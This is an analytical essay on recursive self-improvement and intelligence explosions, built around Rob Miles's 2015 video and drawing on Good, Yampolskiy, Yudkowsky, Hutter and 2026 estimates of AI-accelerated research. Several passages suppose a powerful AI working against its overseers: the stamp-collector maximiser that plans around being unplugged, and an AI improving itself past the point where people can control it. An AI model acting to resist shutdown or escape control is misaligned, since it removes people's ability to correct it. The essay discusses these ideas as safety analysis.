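# Rob Miles's 2015 Computerphile video on AI self-improvement

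## The video and its argument

Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, published the ten-minute video "AI Self Improvement" on 24 July 2015. The video is about an idea that goes back to the 1950s, that people might build a machine that is better than they are at designing artificial intelligence, and that this machine might then build one that is better still at the same work. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and a large, fast rise in machine ability resulting from it is called an intelligence explosion.

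The presenter, Robert Miles, studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and made his first videos for Computerphile while working towards a doctorate in AI. According to the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*, he first took the dangers of advanced AI seriously because of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential author on the subject. Miles now runs his own YouTube channel about these dangers.

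### The series and the stamp collector

Two videos from earlier that year provide background for the argument. Computerphile's *Holy Grail of AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2015), from 1 May, is about generality in intelligence and why AI could not do what humans can. General intelligence is the ability to pursue goals across many kinds of task. Miles explained the distinction between general and narrow intelligence at more length six years later, in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). His example was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays Go far better than any human. AlphaGo can reason only about the Go board, so it cannot consider the possibility of someone unplugging its computer, or guard against it. A general system would reason about the wider world, including the plug, and if losing power would keep it from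 its goal, it would take that into account in its plans.

In Computerphile's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (17 June 2015), Miles discussed the danger of assuming that a general AI will be the same as a human intelligence. His example was the deadly stamp collector, an imagined machine that pursues one goal with enormous power. Nick Hay, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out a machine of this kind in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S.* quotes. A stamp enthusiast builds a device and connects it to the internet for one year. Its model of the universe captures how likely each state of the world is, predicts the data packets that will arrive and simulates the effect of any packets the device sends. For every possible sequence of packets, the device predicts the resulting state of the world and counts the stamps collected. It then sends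 the sequence with the highest count.

The device never checks whether its owner meant this. A human collector might be content with 170,000 stamps, but if some other sequence of packets yields more, the device sends that one. Hay's story ends with a world full of stamps and nothing else going on.

Nobody could run that design as written. A full-sized internet packet holds about 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so the number of different packets of that size has more than 3,600 digits. The device would have to work through every sequence of them. Miles acknowledged to Clearer Thinking that nothing in the real world behaves like a perfect maximiser, and that it would be pretty silly to build a general AI and have it collect stamps. He defended such examples as idealisations that show what happens if a machine always picks the highest-scoring action and the score leaves out nearly everything people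 care about. The closer a real system comes to the ideal, the more the problem applies to it.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build a machine that powerful. Computerphile's *AI Self Improvement* (2015) starts from this doubt. In its description of the video, Computerphile asks, "what if we can't create something so powerful?", and counters with another question: what if people design an AI "that's better at AI design than us?" This account of the video is based on that description.

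The second question changes what people would have to build. They would need to build a good designer of AI, not the stamp collector or anything as powerful, because that designer or one of its successors could then build such a machine. A stamp collector might therefore exist even if human engineers could never build one themselves.

### Good's premises

The reasoning behind this reply goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine that is "good enough" could be put to work designing an even better one, and that an explosion would then clearly occur. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing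 machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

With AI design in the place of machine design in general, the argument has four premises:

1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. That machine can design another that is better at the job than itself.
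3. The step repeats, with each machine designing its successor.
4. The gains become large, and they come fast.

The word "self" in "self-improvement" fits this loosely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, pointed out that such a chain might replace most of the source code from one generation to the next. His *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) therefore describes the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. He was stricter about the word "recursive". Buying more memory doesn't count, because it makes a program faster but no better at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster type of memory would count.

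### Why skill at AI design is enough

Good's 1965 definition is much stronger than his conclusion requires. He defines a machine that surpasses people at everything, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. The argument would work equally well for a machine that could not play chess or hold a conversation, provided it designed AI better than its makers. Good's 1959 wording, "good enough", is closer to this weaker condition, and premise 1 above requires nothing more.

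The weaker requirement also makes "better" easier to define. Yampolskiy noted that a new version of a general-purpose program may improve in one area and get worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether it is an improvement. If only the machine's ability to design AI matters, versions can be compared on that one measure.

It does leave a gap, though. A chain of machines that are each better at AI design gives you, strictly speaking, only better AI designers. To get something like the stamp collector, one of them has to design a machine that is powerful at other things. This further step seems modest, since designing AI for other tasks is a large part of what AI designers do.

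The more serious worry is that a machine may not be able to design AI well without broader abilities. AI research involves mathematics, programming, planning experiments, judging which results to believe and deciding what to try next. A machine that could do all of it might have to be close to generally intelligent already, which would make premise 1 not much easier to satisfy than the demand for a human-level AI. In Liron Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, a podcast interview from about ten years after the video, Miles said it would be enough to have automated AI researchers that do the whole job and work together in large communities. He treated progress toward that point as a matter of degree, measured by how long a system works before a human checks on it. A system that needs a check every two minutes is a tool, while one that works for a month can finish an entire research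 project.

This is roughly what people now mean by the phrase. In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept with no working example. In the 2026 podcast episode *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krohn explained that the term refers to an AI good enough at AI research to build a more capable successor. Krohn linked the term's sudden popularity to a report by the AI company Anthropic on its own engineering.

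### Where the objections fall

Anyone who doubts that people can start the process at all is doubting premise 1. Computerphile presented one such doubt six weeks after the Miles video, in *The Singularity & Friendly AI?* (2015), where Sean Holden of the University of Cambridge explained how difficult human-level AI is. Yampolskiy reports a sharper version from some critics, who say the process is circular because only a machine with more than human ability could start it, and the process was supposed to produce that machine. The distinction between design skill and general power weakens this objection, because the first machine has to exceed people at only one job. If that job turns out to need most of the abilities that people have, much of the objection still stands.

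Premise 2 is that a machine can design an AI better than itself. Yampolskiy calls the question of whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one the fundamental open problem of the field. Whether premise 2 follows from premise 1 depends on what "better at designing AI" means. Suppose it means that the machine can design a better AI than any that people can design. Since people designed the machine, its best design would also be better than the machine itself. On this reading, premise 2 follows from premise 1, and anyone who wants to resist the argument has to dispute an earlier or later step. But a machine might also count as better because it produces designs of the same quality more quickly or more cheaply. That machine would speed up research without ever designing an AI better than itself, so premise 2 would need separate support.

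Some of the support on offer is of the wrong kind. Yampolskiy collects a long list of advantages that AI systems might have over human programmers. They would need no sleep, one could copy them instantly, the copies could work towards a common goal with little overhead, and their source code is easier to change than DNA. Most of these mean more work per day. Fewer of them, such as expert knowledge of every field at once and freedom from human biases, bear directly on whether the designs would be better. (In practice the two are hard to separate, because a researcher who can try a thousand ideas will usually end up with a better one than a researcher who can try ten.)

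The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thought that a machine above a critical size could build others more complex and more capable than itself. Below that size, he wrote, machines produce ones simpler than themselves, and the process runs down. If he was right, "good enough" in Good's early version refers to a real boundary, but we still don't know where it lies, or on which side of it a machine slightly better than human engineers would fall.

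The philosopher David Chalmers framed the repetition in premise 3 as a mathematical induction, which Yampolskiy summarises. If a system AI₀ can produce a slightly more capable AI₁, and the same holds at each later step, then after n generations AIₙ is superintelligent. The induction depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. It fails if any machine in the sequence is more capable than its maker but no better at designing machines. A limit on what software or hardware can do would eventually produce such a machine, and Yampolskiy leaves open whether the number of worthwhile rewrites is finite.

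An endless series of improvements can still add up to a small total. If each machine is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows more than tenfold after 25 generations. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, even though every machine is better than the one before it. In that case premises 1 to 3 are true and premise 4 is false. This leaves room for the objection from diminishing returns, which says that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Yampolskiy comes close to ruling out the objection by definition when he writes that a true recursively self-improving system is "theorized not to be subject to diminishing returns". But a definition can't answer the objection, because each AI can build a better one without any guarantee that the returns won't diminish.

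Premise 4 also includes a separate assumption about speed. If each of those 10% generations takes a year, the tenfold gain takes about 25 years. If the designers instead get faster in proportion to their ability, the first 25 generations take about ten years and the next 25, which bring another tenfold gain, take eleven months. People usually mean this second pattern when they talk about an intelligence explosion, and it requires every part of the design process to get faster, including the parts that wait on people. Miles told Shapira that a human in the loop limits how much faster things can go. Yampolskiy similarly wrote in 2015 that human scientists who use steadily better software tools to write better AI are at most improving it recursively in an indirect way, since the scientists themselves stay the same.

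The premises also leave open whether the gains would go to one project or spread across many. This became a central issue between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph.

As for size, much depends on how much room there is above human ability. Miles told Shapira that he thinks there is plenty. He argued that culture changes far faster than biology, so a species should develop a technological civilisation almost as soon as it is intelligent enough. If one of our less intelligent ancestors had been capable of it, that ancestor would have built one first, so humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed. He also pointed out that large numbers of humans are already a physical system that can do enormously more than one human. Both are decent reasons to doubt that human intelligence is anywhere near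 a maximum. Neither is much evidence of how hard each step upwards would be, and the second is an example of adding more brains, which is closer to buying extra memory than to finding a better design.

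## Can software keep improving itself?

The objection that software can only improve itself so far combines three claims: that a program cannot make anything more capable than itself, that software on fixed hardware has a limit, and that this limit is close to human ability. If the first claim were true, premise 2 would be false and self-improvement would never start. The second claim alone would not refute Good's argument, because self-improvement could still go far above human ability before it stopped. Anyone who objects that there is a limit therefore also has to show that it is low.

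### Can a program make a more capable one?

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that software can't keep improving itself. Suppose a program cannot solve some hard problem. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then rewriting itself was one step in solving it, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the supposition. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the new one.

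The proof works only if "can solve" covers everything a program might eventually do, including anything it might build along the way. By that definition, the engineers who made AlphaGo could already beat the best Go players, because they could build a program that did. In practice, we care how well a system performs in a reasonable time, and AlphaGo's makers built a program that was better at Go than they were. Although the proof counts a machine as having its successor's abilities from the start, it doesn't stop the machine from building a better AI designer than itself.

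Yampolskiy takes a more technical argument from Matt Mahoney. It uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce a program. If a program writes its successor without outside input, and each successor does the same, you can fully describe the millionth program by giving the first program and the number 1,000,000, which adds only about 20 bits. In general, the nth program contains at most about log₂ n bits more information than the first. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

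The mathematics is sound, but information in this sense is a poor measure of ability. A very short program can play perfect chess by searching every line to the end of the game, and with enough computing power it would beat much longer programs. Mahoney's result also assumes that the program receives no information from outside, whereas an AI that runs experiments or collects data gains information all the time.

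Self-understanding might be another obstacle. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and Yampolskiy suggests that a system may need ever more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex. This would be serious if designers had to understand a whole design before improving it. But evolution produced human brains without any understanding, and engineers routinely improve large programs that no one person fully understands.

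Both rely on testing, however, and Yampolskiy raises a harder problem with that. To check that its successor is more intelligent, a system has to test for intelligence above its own level, and nobody knows how to do that in general. The problem is probably smaller for AI design than for intelligence as a whole, because you can often measure how well a design works even if you could never have thought of it.

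### A compiler applied to itself

The usual example of self-improvement that stops is an optimising compiler, a program that translates code into a form that machines can run and makes the translated program faster. Suppose it cuts running times by 20% and takes 100 seconds to translate its own source code. The result is a new copy of the compiler that does the same job in 80 seconds. Using this copy to translate the source code again gives another 80-second compiler rather than a 64-second one, because the new copy follows the same instructions as the old one and so produces the same output, just faster.

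Real cases may be slightly less tidy. Yampolskiy suggests a gain of perhaps 20% on the first application and 3% on the second, which would take the 100 seconds down to 80 and then to 77.6, with no gain at all after a few more rounds. (One way to get a small second gain is for the compiler to work under a time limit, since a faster copy can try a few more options before it has to stop.)

Both sceptics and believers use the example of a compiler. The science fiction author Ted Chiang compared AIs to compilers, which can improve themselves only up to a point. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* says his New Yorker essay examines the idea of programs that design better versions of themselves without end. Yudkowsky, who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely, refers to the "parable of the optimizing compiler" in a 2008 blog post reprinted in *The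 Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His compiler makes itself 50% faster, "but only once", because the changes don't increase its ability to make future changes.

Hanson had asked how much computers had raised the productivity of office workers, and Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong thing to measure. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which it can't do. Someone who overestimates the typewriter's share of the work tenfold will expect a 20% improvement and get 2%. Self-improvement depends on whether better tools help people make better tools again.

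In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the same debate, Yudkowsky compares the compiler to a single bond. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there. If they instead start with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvest 80% of the interest, their holding grows by 4% a year and doubles about every 18 years.

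He also gives a test for telling these cases apart, which is whether adding money from outside raises earning power. It does for the person who reinvests. The equivalent test for the compiler is to run it on a computer that is twice as fast. It finishes in half the time, but its output is the same.

The loop continues only if each new version can find improvements that the old one could not. An AI that designs AI might manage this, because it can change the instructions as well as how fast they run. It might find a new learning method, and a system trained with that method might find another that the first AI would have missed. This isn't guaranteed, and Yudkowsky didn't claim it was. He wrote in the discussion under his post that most AIs wouldn't take off, and that a process turned on itself can "bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded.

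### The bootstrap fallacy

Early attempts to build a program that meets this condition were discouraging. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that many researchers had come to call the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy" after half a century of trying to build learning systems that could improve themselves. The systems kept stalling at a disappointingly low level. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they also stalled after appearing to work well at first.

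Hall accepts that many particular learning machines have such a limit, but disputes that all possible ones do. Evolution is one of his counterexamples. Like AM, it searches for structures and builds on what it finds, and every new structure makes the space of possibilities larger. If that growth always imposed a limit, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to adapt it.

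The argument he finds most compelling compares individual scientists with the scientific community. An individual scientist has a limited memory, gets set in their ways and eventually dies. The community doesn't seem to have any such limit, because it can replace one set of assumptions with another. Hall argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that emulates a scientific community, and it could keep learning in the same way.

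This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the process must stop early, but it is weaker evidence that the process could continue forever, since a few centuries of scientific progress can't rule out a later limit. Also, the scientists themselves stay the same, like the human programmers Yampolskiy described.

Hall concludes that any takeoff would be slower than others had imagined. He thinks the average human mind may be just short of the level at which unlimited improvement becomes possible. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might therefore just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. People would have to raise human-level AIs to the standard of research scientists, and build a whole community of them, before the feedback could really begin. Miles told Shapira something similar about communities of automated researchers.

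Nobody has yet produced a clear counterexample to the bootstrap fallacy. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think recursively self-improving systems had been achieved yet, but warned that they could arrive before most institutions are prepared. But if Hall is right that a learning system has to reach a certain level before the loop can start, we can infer fairly little from the long record of failure, because a program would stall whether it was just below that level or far below it.

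### Ceilings on fixed hardware

Software on fixed hardware cannot keep improving forever. A computer with finite memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. A sequence in which each program is better than the previous one can never repeat a program, so it must eventually end. But the number of possible programs is so large that we can't infer from this how good the final program would be.

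Yampolskiy goes further and suggests that self-improving systems would all converge on the same software. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, systems with different starting points would each reach it and then shrink their code to gain speed, until they all arrived at the smallest program with that ability. He notes that this fails if several equally small programs are equally good, or if the systems specialise in different environments. Even if he is right, convergence would only mean that improvement eventually stops, possibly at a very high level of intelligence.

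The AI researcher Marcus Hutter is more pessimistic. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a society of intelligent programs with a fixed amount of computing power, and writes that an intelligence explosion there "seems implausible", even if the algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this beyond noting that the inhabitants couldn't build themselves faster computers.

His distinction between faster and better thinking is more useful. If you speed up a mind and its surroundings equally, the mind notices no change, except that anything outside those surroundings appears to slow down. If you speed up only the mind, it has longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, although there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a given amount of information. The program also has to use the extra time well. Hutter points out that on realistic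 learning problems, many algorithms level off below the best possible result, however much computing power they have.

Speed also can't always make up for a worse design. Yudkowsky's example is a chimpanzee, which has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity but can't do in four years what a human does in one. Hall similarly compares us with Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours and whose technology, by his account, hardly changed for 100,000 years. If the difference lay in how their brains worked, roughly the same amount of hardware can give very different results. That is only a weak reason to doubt Hutter's pessimism, because differences in population or culture might also explain the gap.

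Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives a more precise limit. For some problems, every known method of finding the exact answer takes roughly twice as long each time the problem grows by one item, so a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Most computer scientists believe no shortcut exists. If they are right, Yampolskiy says, people and machines will only ever solve such problems approximately, and better solutions will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. He thinks building self-improving software is probably one of these problems.

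The last step is too strong, since a better algorithm often finds a better approximate answer on the same computer. More importantly, the objection only rules out finding the best possible AI design. Human engineers face the same limits and get by with designs that are good enough. To go far beyond people, a machine would need designs far better than theirs, but these could still be a long way from the best possible. Yampolskiy largely agrees. He thinks self-improvement would eventually end, but that there is plenty of room above human intelligence and the result would still look like superintelligence.

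The hardware does not have to stay fixed either. Physics limits how fast any computer can run and how much energy it needs, but Yampolskiy and Hutter agree that today's computers are far from those limits. How quickly an AI could get more computing power is a separate question that depends on bottlenecks in research.

### How close people are to the ceiling

There is little support for the claim that people are already near the limit of possible intelligence, though it would greatly weaken the argument if it were true. Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist whom Yampolskiy discusses, comes fairly close to defending it. He arranges cognitive systems in a hierarchy and argues that an AI that reaches the human level is unlikely to get much higher, because the levels above require information that no computer can compute. He does expect future machines to solve the same problems as people, but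 much faster and more reliably.

That is a large concession. Hall estimated that a machine thinking a thousand times faster than a person could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Even if its ideas were no better than ours, such a machine would get through a great deal of AI research.

Hutter approaches the question with a formal measure of intelligence that scores every agent between 0 and 1. The score is the agent's expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the top score, but no computer can run it, so real machines can only get closer to it.

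A maximum score seems to rule out an explosion, but this depends partly on the scale. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than 1%. If you measure 1/(1 − I) instead, where I is the original score, the same step takes you from 100 to 1,000. Hutter thinks the original scale is the more plausible one for a game like chess. In a society of agents close to AIXI, however, he suggests that a tiny lead might make all the difference to who survives or holds power. He sees no good argument that people are close to the top, and doubts that they are, but he can't rule it out. (Miles's argument that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence for a civilisation points in the same direction.)

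Another reason to suspect a low ceiling is that the world is hard to predict, however clever you are. Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that small measurement errors grow over time, so predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements twice as accurate would then add only two days of useful forecast, and even a superintelligence would need measurements 32 times as accurate to add ten. Sotala accepts that such limits are real but replies that this doesn't show people are anywhere near them.

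Sotala looks for evidence in research on human expertise. Experts mostly recognise what kind of situation they are in, and don't reason through every option. They learn this through practice with good feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, while parole officers, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers perform badly. Where feedback is poor, experienced people may be hardly better than novices.

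It isn't obvious how much room this leaves for AI. Stockbrokers' poor performance might mean that a better learner could do far more, or that there is little to learn. Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and he focuses on simulating what might happen and recognising patterns.

For recursive self-improvement, though, the limit that matters is how good a system can get at designing AI. Feedback on AI design is often good because you can run a new program and measure how well it does.

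Miles later started Stampy's AI Safety Info, an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI. In its answer on recursive self-improvement, AI Safety Info says the danger is that even fairly modest improvements might take an AI past the point where people can control it, rather than that improvement could hypothetically be endless. This claim is weaker than that of an intelligence explosion and easier to defend, because it could be true even if software can't improve itself very far. But it makes the danger depend heavily on how close an AI already is to escaping human control when it starts to improve itself, which we can't work out from the limits of software.

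## Does each improvement get harder to find?

Even if software is far from its limit, each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and the rest take more people and more time. An AI that takes over the work starts with the problems people haven't solved. It may be better at research than its predecessor, but progress slows down if the difficulty of finding the next improvement has grown by more than the AI's ability has.

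Improvements have become harder to find in many other fields. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour over time. They add that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that some of the most valuable research is hard to divide among many people.

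In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this is true of science as a whole. Discoveries give scientists better tools to make more discoveries, and research effort has grown fast, yet science advances at a steady pace. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected human intelligence to rise with civilisation and AI at the same linear pace.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement is only one factor in how fast machines gain ability. Go programs had recently become much better, very quickly, without anything he would call a self-improving AI. He also remarked that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the standpoint of 1517.

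The Go example shows that one field can move much faster than science in general, although Go has exact rules and every game has a clear result. The comparison with 1517 is fair, since steady progress can add up to a great deal. But we can't infer from either example how quickly AI research gets harder, or whether better AI researchers could keep up.

### The returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky had already put the question in a more useful form in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks what returns come from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises his definition of an intelligence explosion as a process in which investing cognitive resources in improving cognition accelerates the returns from those investments.

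A simple model makes this precise. Let A be the level of the software, measured by how much research AIs can do in a month on a fixed set of computers, and let R be all the research anyone has done so far. Suppose that

A = R^r

where r, the returns parameter, is the number of times A doubles when R doubles. Suppose also that AIs do all the research, so that R grows at a rate proportional to A.

To double A, the AIs have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). The amount of new research that each doubling needs therefore also grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) from one doubling to the next. But the AIs work twice as fast as they did one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the first four look like this:

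| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | four times as much | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three rows, but at r = 2 progress still accelerates because the AIs get faster more quickly than the work gets harder. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to reject premise 4 of Good's argument, that the gains become large and come fast. A critic also has to show that r is below 1 or that something outside the model holds progress back.

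At r = 0.5 the software keeps improving by the same amount every year, reaching twice its starting level after one year, four times after three and eight times after seven. Chollet expected this kind of linear improvement.

The model can't hold forever when r is above 1. At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would occur in the first 41 months. Real software would reach its limits first, and as it approached them, r would have to fall below 1.

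The model also shows why Chollet's observation doesn't settle the matter. If total research doubles every four years and the software doubles every two, progress is a steady percentage a year, effort is growing fast, and r is 2. If research has to double every year to produce the same progress, r is 0.5. An explosion looks less likely on this record if "steady" means equal additions each year rather than equal percentages, but which description fits depends on the units, and science has no agreed unit of progress.

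The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it is going when AIs take over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that the takeover could bring a very large jump in labour. OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) a day, and an AI uses about 500,000 on a task that would fill a researcher's working day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once Chan and colleagues allow for uncertainty, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AIs as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's.

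Suppose, much more cautiously, that automation makes research ten times faster overnight and that r is only 0.5. The first four doublings take 18 months instead of 15 years. After that, progress becomes slow again, but the software is already sixteen times better. So even an r well below 1 allows a burst of rapid progress, though not a self-sustaining one.

### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who both worked on the Chan paper, asked in 2025 whether automated AI research would cause an explosion through software alone. The Chan paper takes its numbers from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and measured effort by the number of people who had published in each. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1.

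To turn these into a forecast, Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the research labour at a given moment. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, λ describes how much progress rises with extra labour, and r is λ/β. If AIs do all the research, E is proportional to A, and progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4.

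With those values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks. This assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottleneck.

The λ value of 1.40 looks doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, whereas duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. If you set λ to 1 and keep r at about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. Most people would still call that an explosion, but the estimated timing is evidently less robust than the conclusion that progress accelerates.

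The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. They come from a period when computing power and research labour grew together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings larger gains at large scale than at small scale. With a fixed stock of computers, r would be lower than the historical estimates.

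On the other side, most estimates leave out improvements made after an AI's main training, such as better ways for it to use tools. They also measure the fall in computing needed to train an AI of a given ability, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the computing needed to run each AI. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in ability is equivalent to. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, a more capable AI may add more to research than the model allows.

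Economists have tested equations like this one on growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would be far outside that range, so I think the forecast mainly shows that measured diminishing returns don't rule one out.

### Computers for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a faster mind without more computers may just accumulate untested ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute here means the computing power available for research.

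Put into the simple model, this changes the result a great deal. When the AIs double their research labour on fixed computers, research goes only 1.46 times as fast. At r = 2, the doublings that took 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months now take 12, 11.6, 11.2 and 10.8. Progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8, which is near the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. (This applies if r measures the return on labour and computing together. Chan and colleagues define r as the return on labour alone, with computing roughly constant, which should already include the effect. But since computing was never constant in the data, their figure probably includes it only in part.)

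The formula may even overstate the chance of an explosion, because it assumes extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computers. Chan and colleagues consider a harsher case, in which experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to be informative about them. In that case, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the computing needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion.

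It isn't clear that experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and better research might improve the extrapolation. But small experiments may miss improvements that only work at scale. Whether experiments have to grow seems to be the most important open question about the objection, and AI companies could run experiments to answer it.

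Computing power was also the limit that AI researchers mentioned most often when Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven mentioned it, some as an engineering problem and others as a possible barrier to explosive growth. Five mentioned a shortage of data. Sixteen expressed some technical scepticism about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

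Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. If so, a million automated researchers could produce a huge amount of work but little more important work than before.

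The interviews are useful for finding out which bottlenecks people in the field take seriously, but not for estimating r. Opinions may have changed since, and the sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. Researchers at the leading companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated research. They have seen more of the evidence, but people who already expected automated research may also have been more likely to join those companies.

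Two other bottlenecks depend on time rather than on computers. One is training, since a large run can take three months or more. In the r = 2 example, the sixth doubling would take just over two months, so if every doubling needed a new training run of that length, the acceleration would stop at about that point. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

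The other bottleneck is tasks that AIs can't do. If AIs do 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole process is only ten times faster, however good the AIs become. Further gains have to come from automating more of the remaining work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that in sessions with its AI, Claude, around 80% of the time goes to waiting for people to respond. This is a serious bottleneck at present, but it would disappear if the company stopped waiting for those responses.

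### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about research at a leading company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

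METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models is not the cause. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on more and more of these benchmarks.

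Doubling the pace of overall progress takes a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so software has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for two to three times. Labour is only one input to software, alongside experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so she puts the figure today at about ten times.

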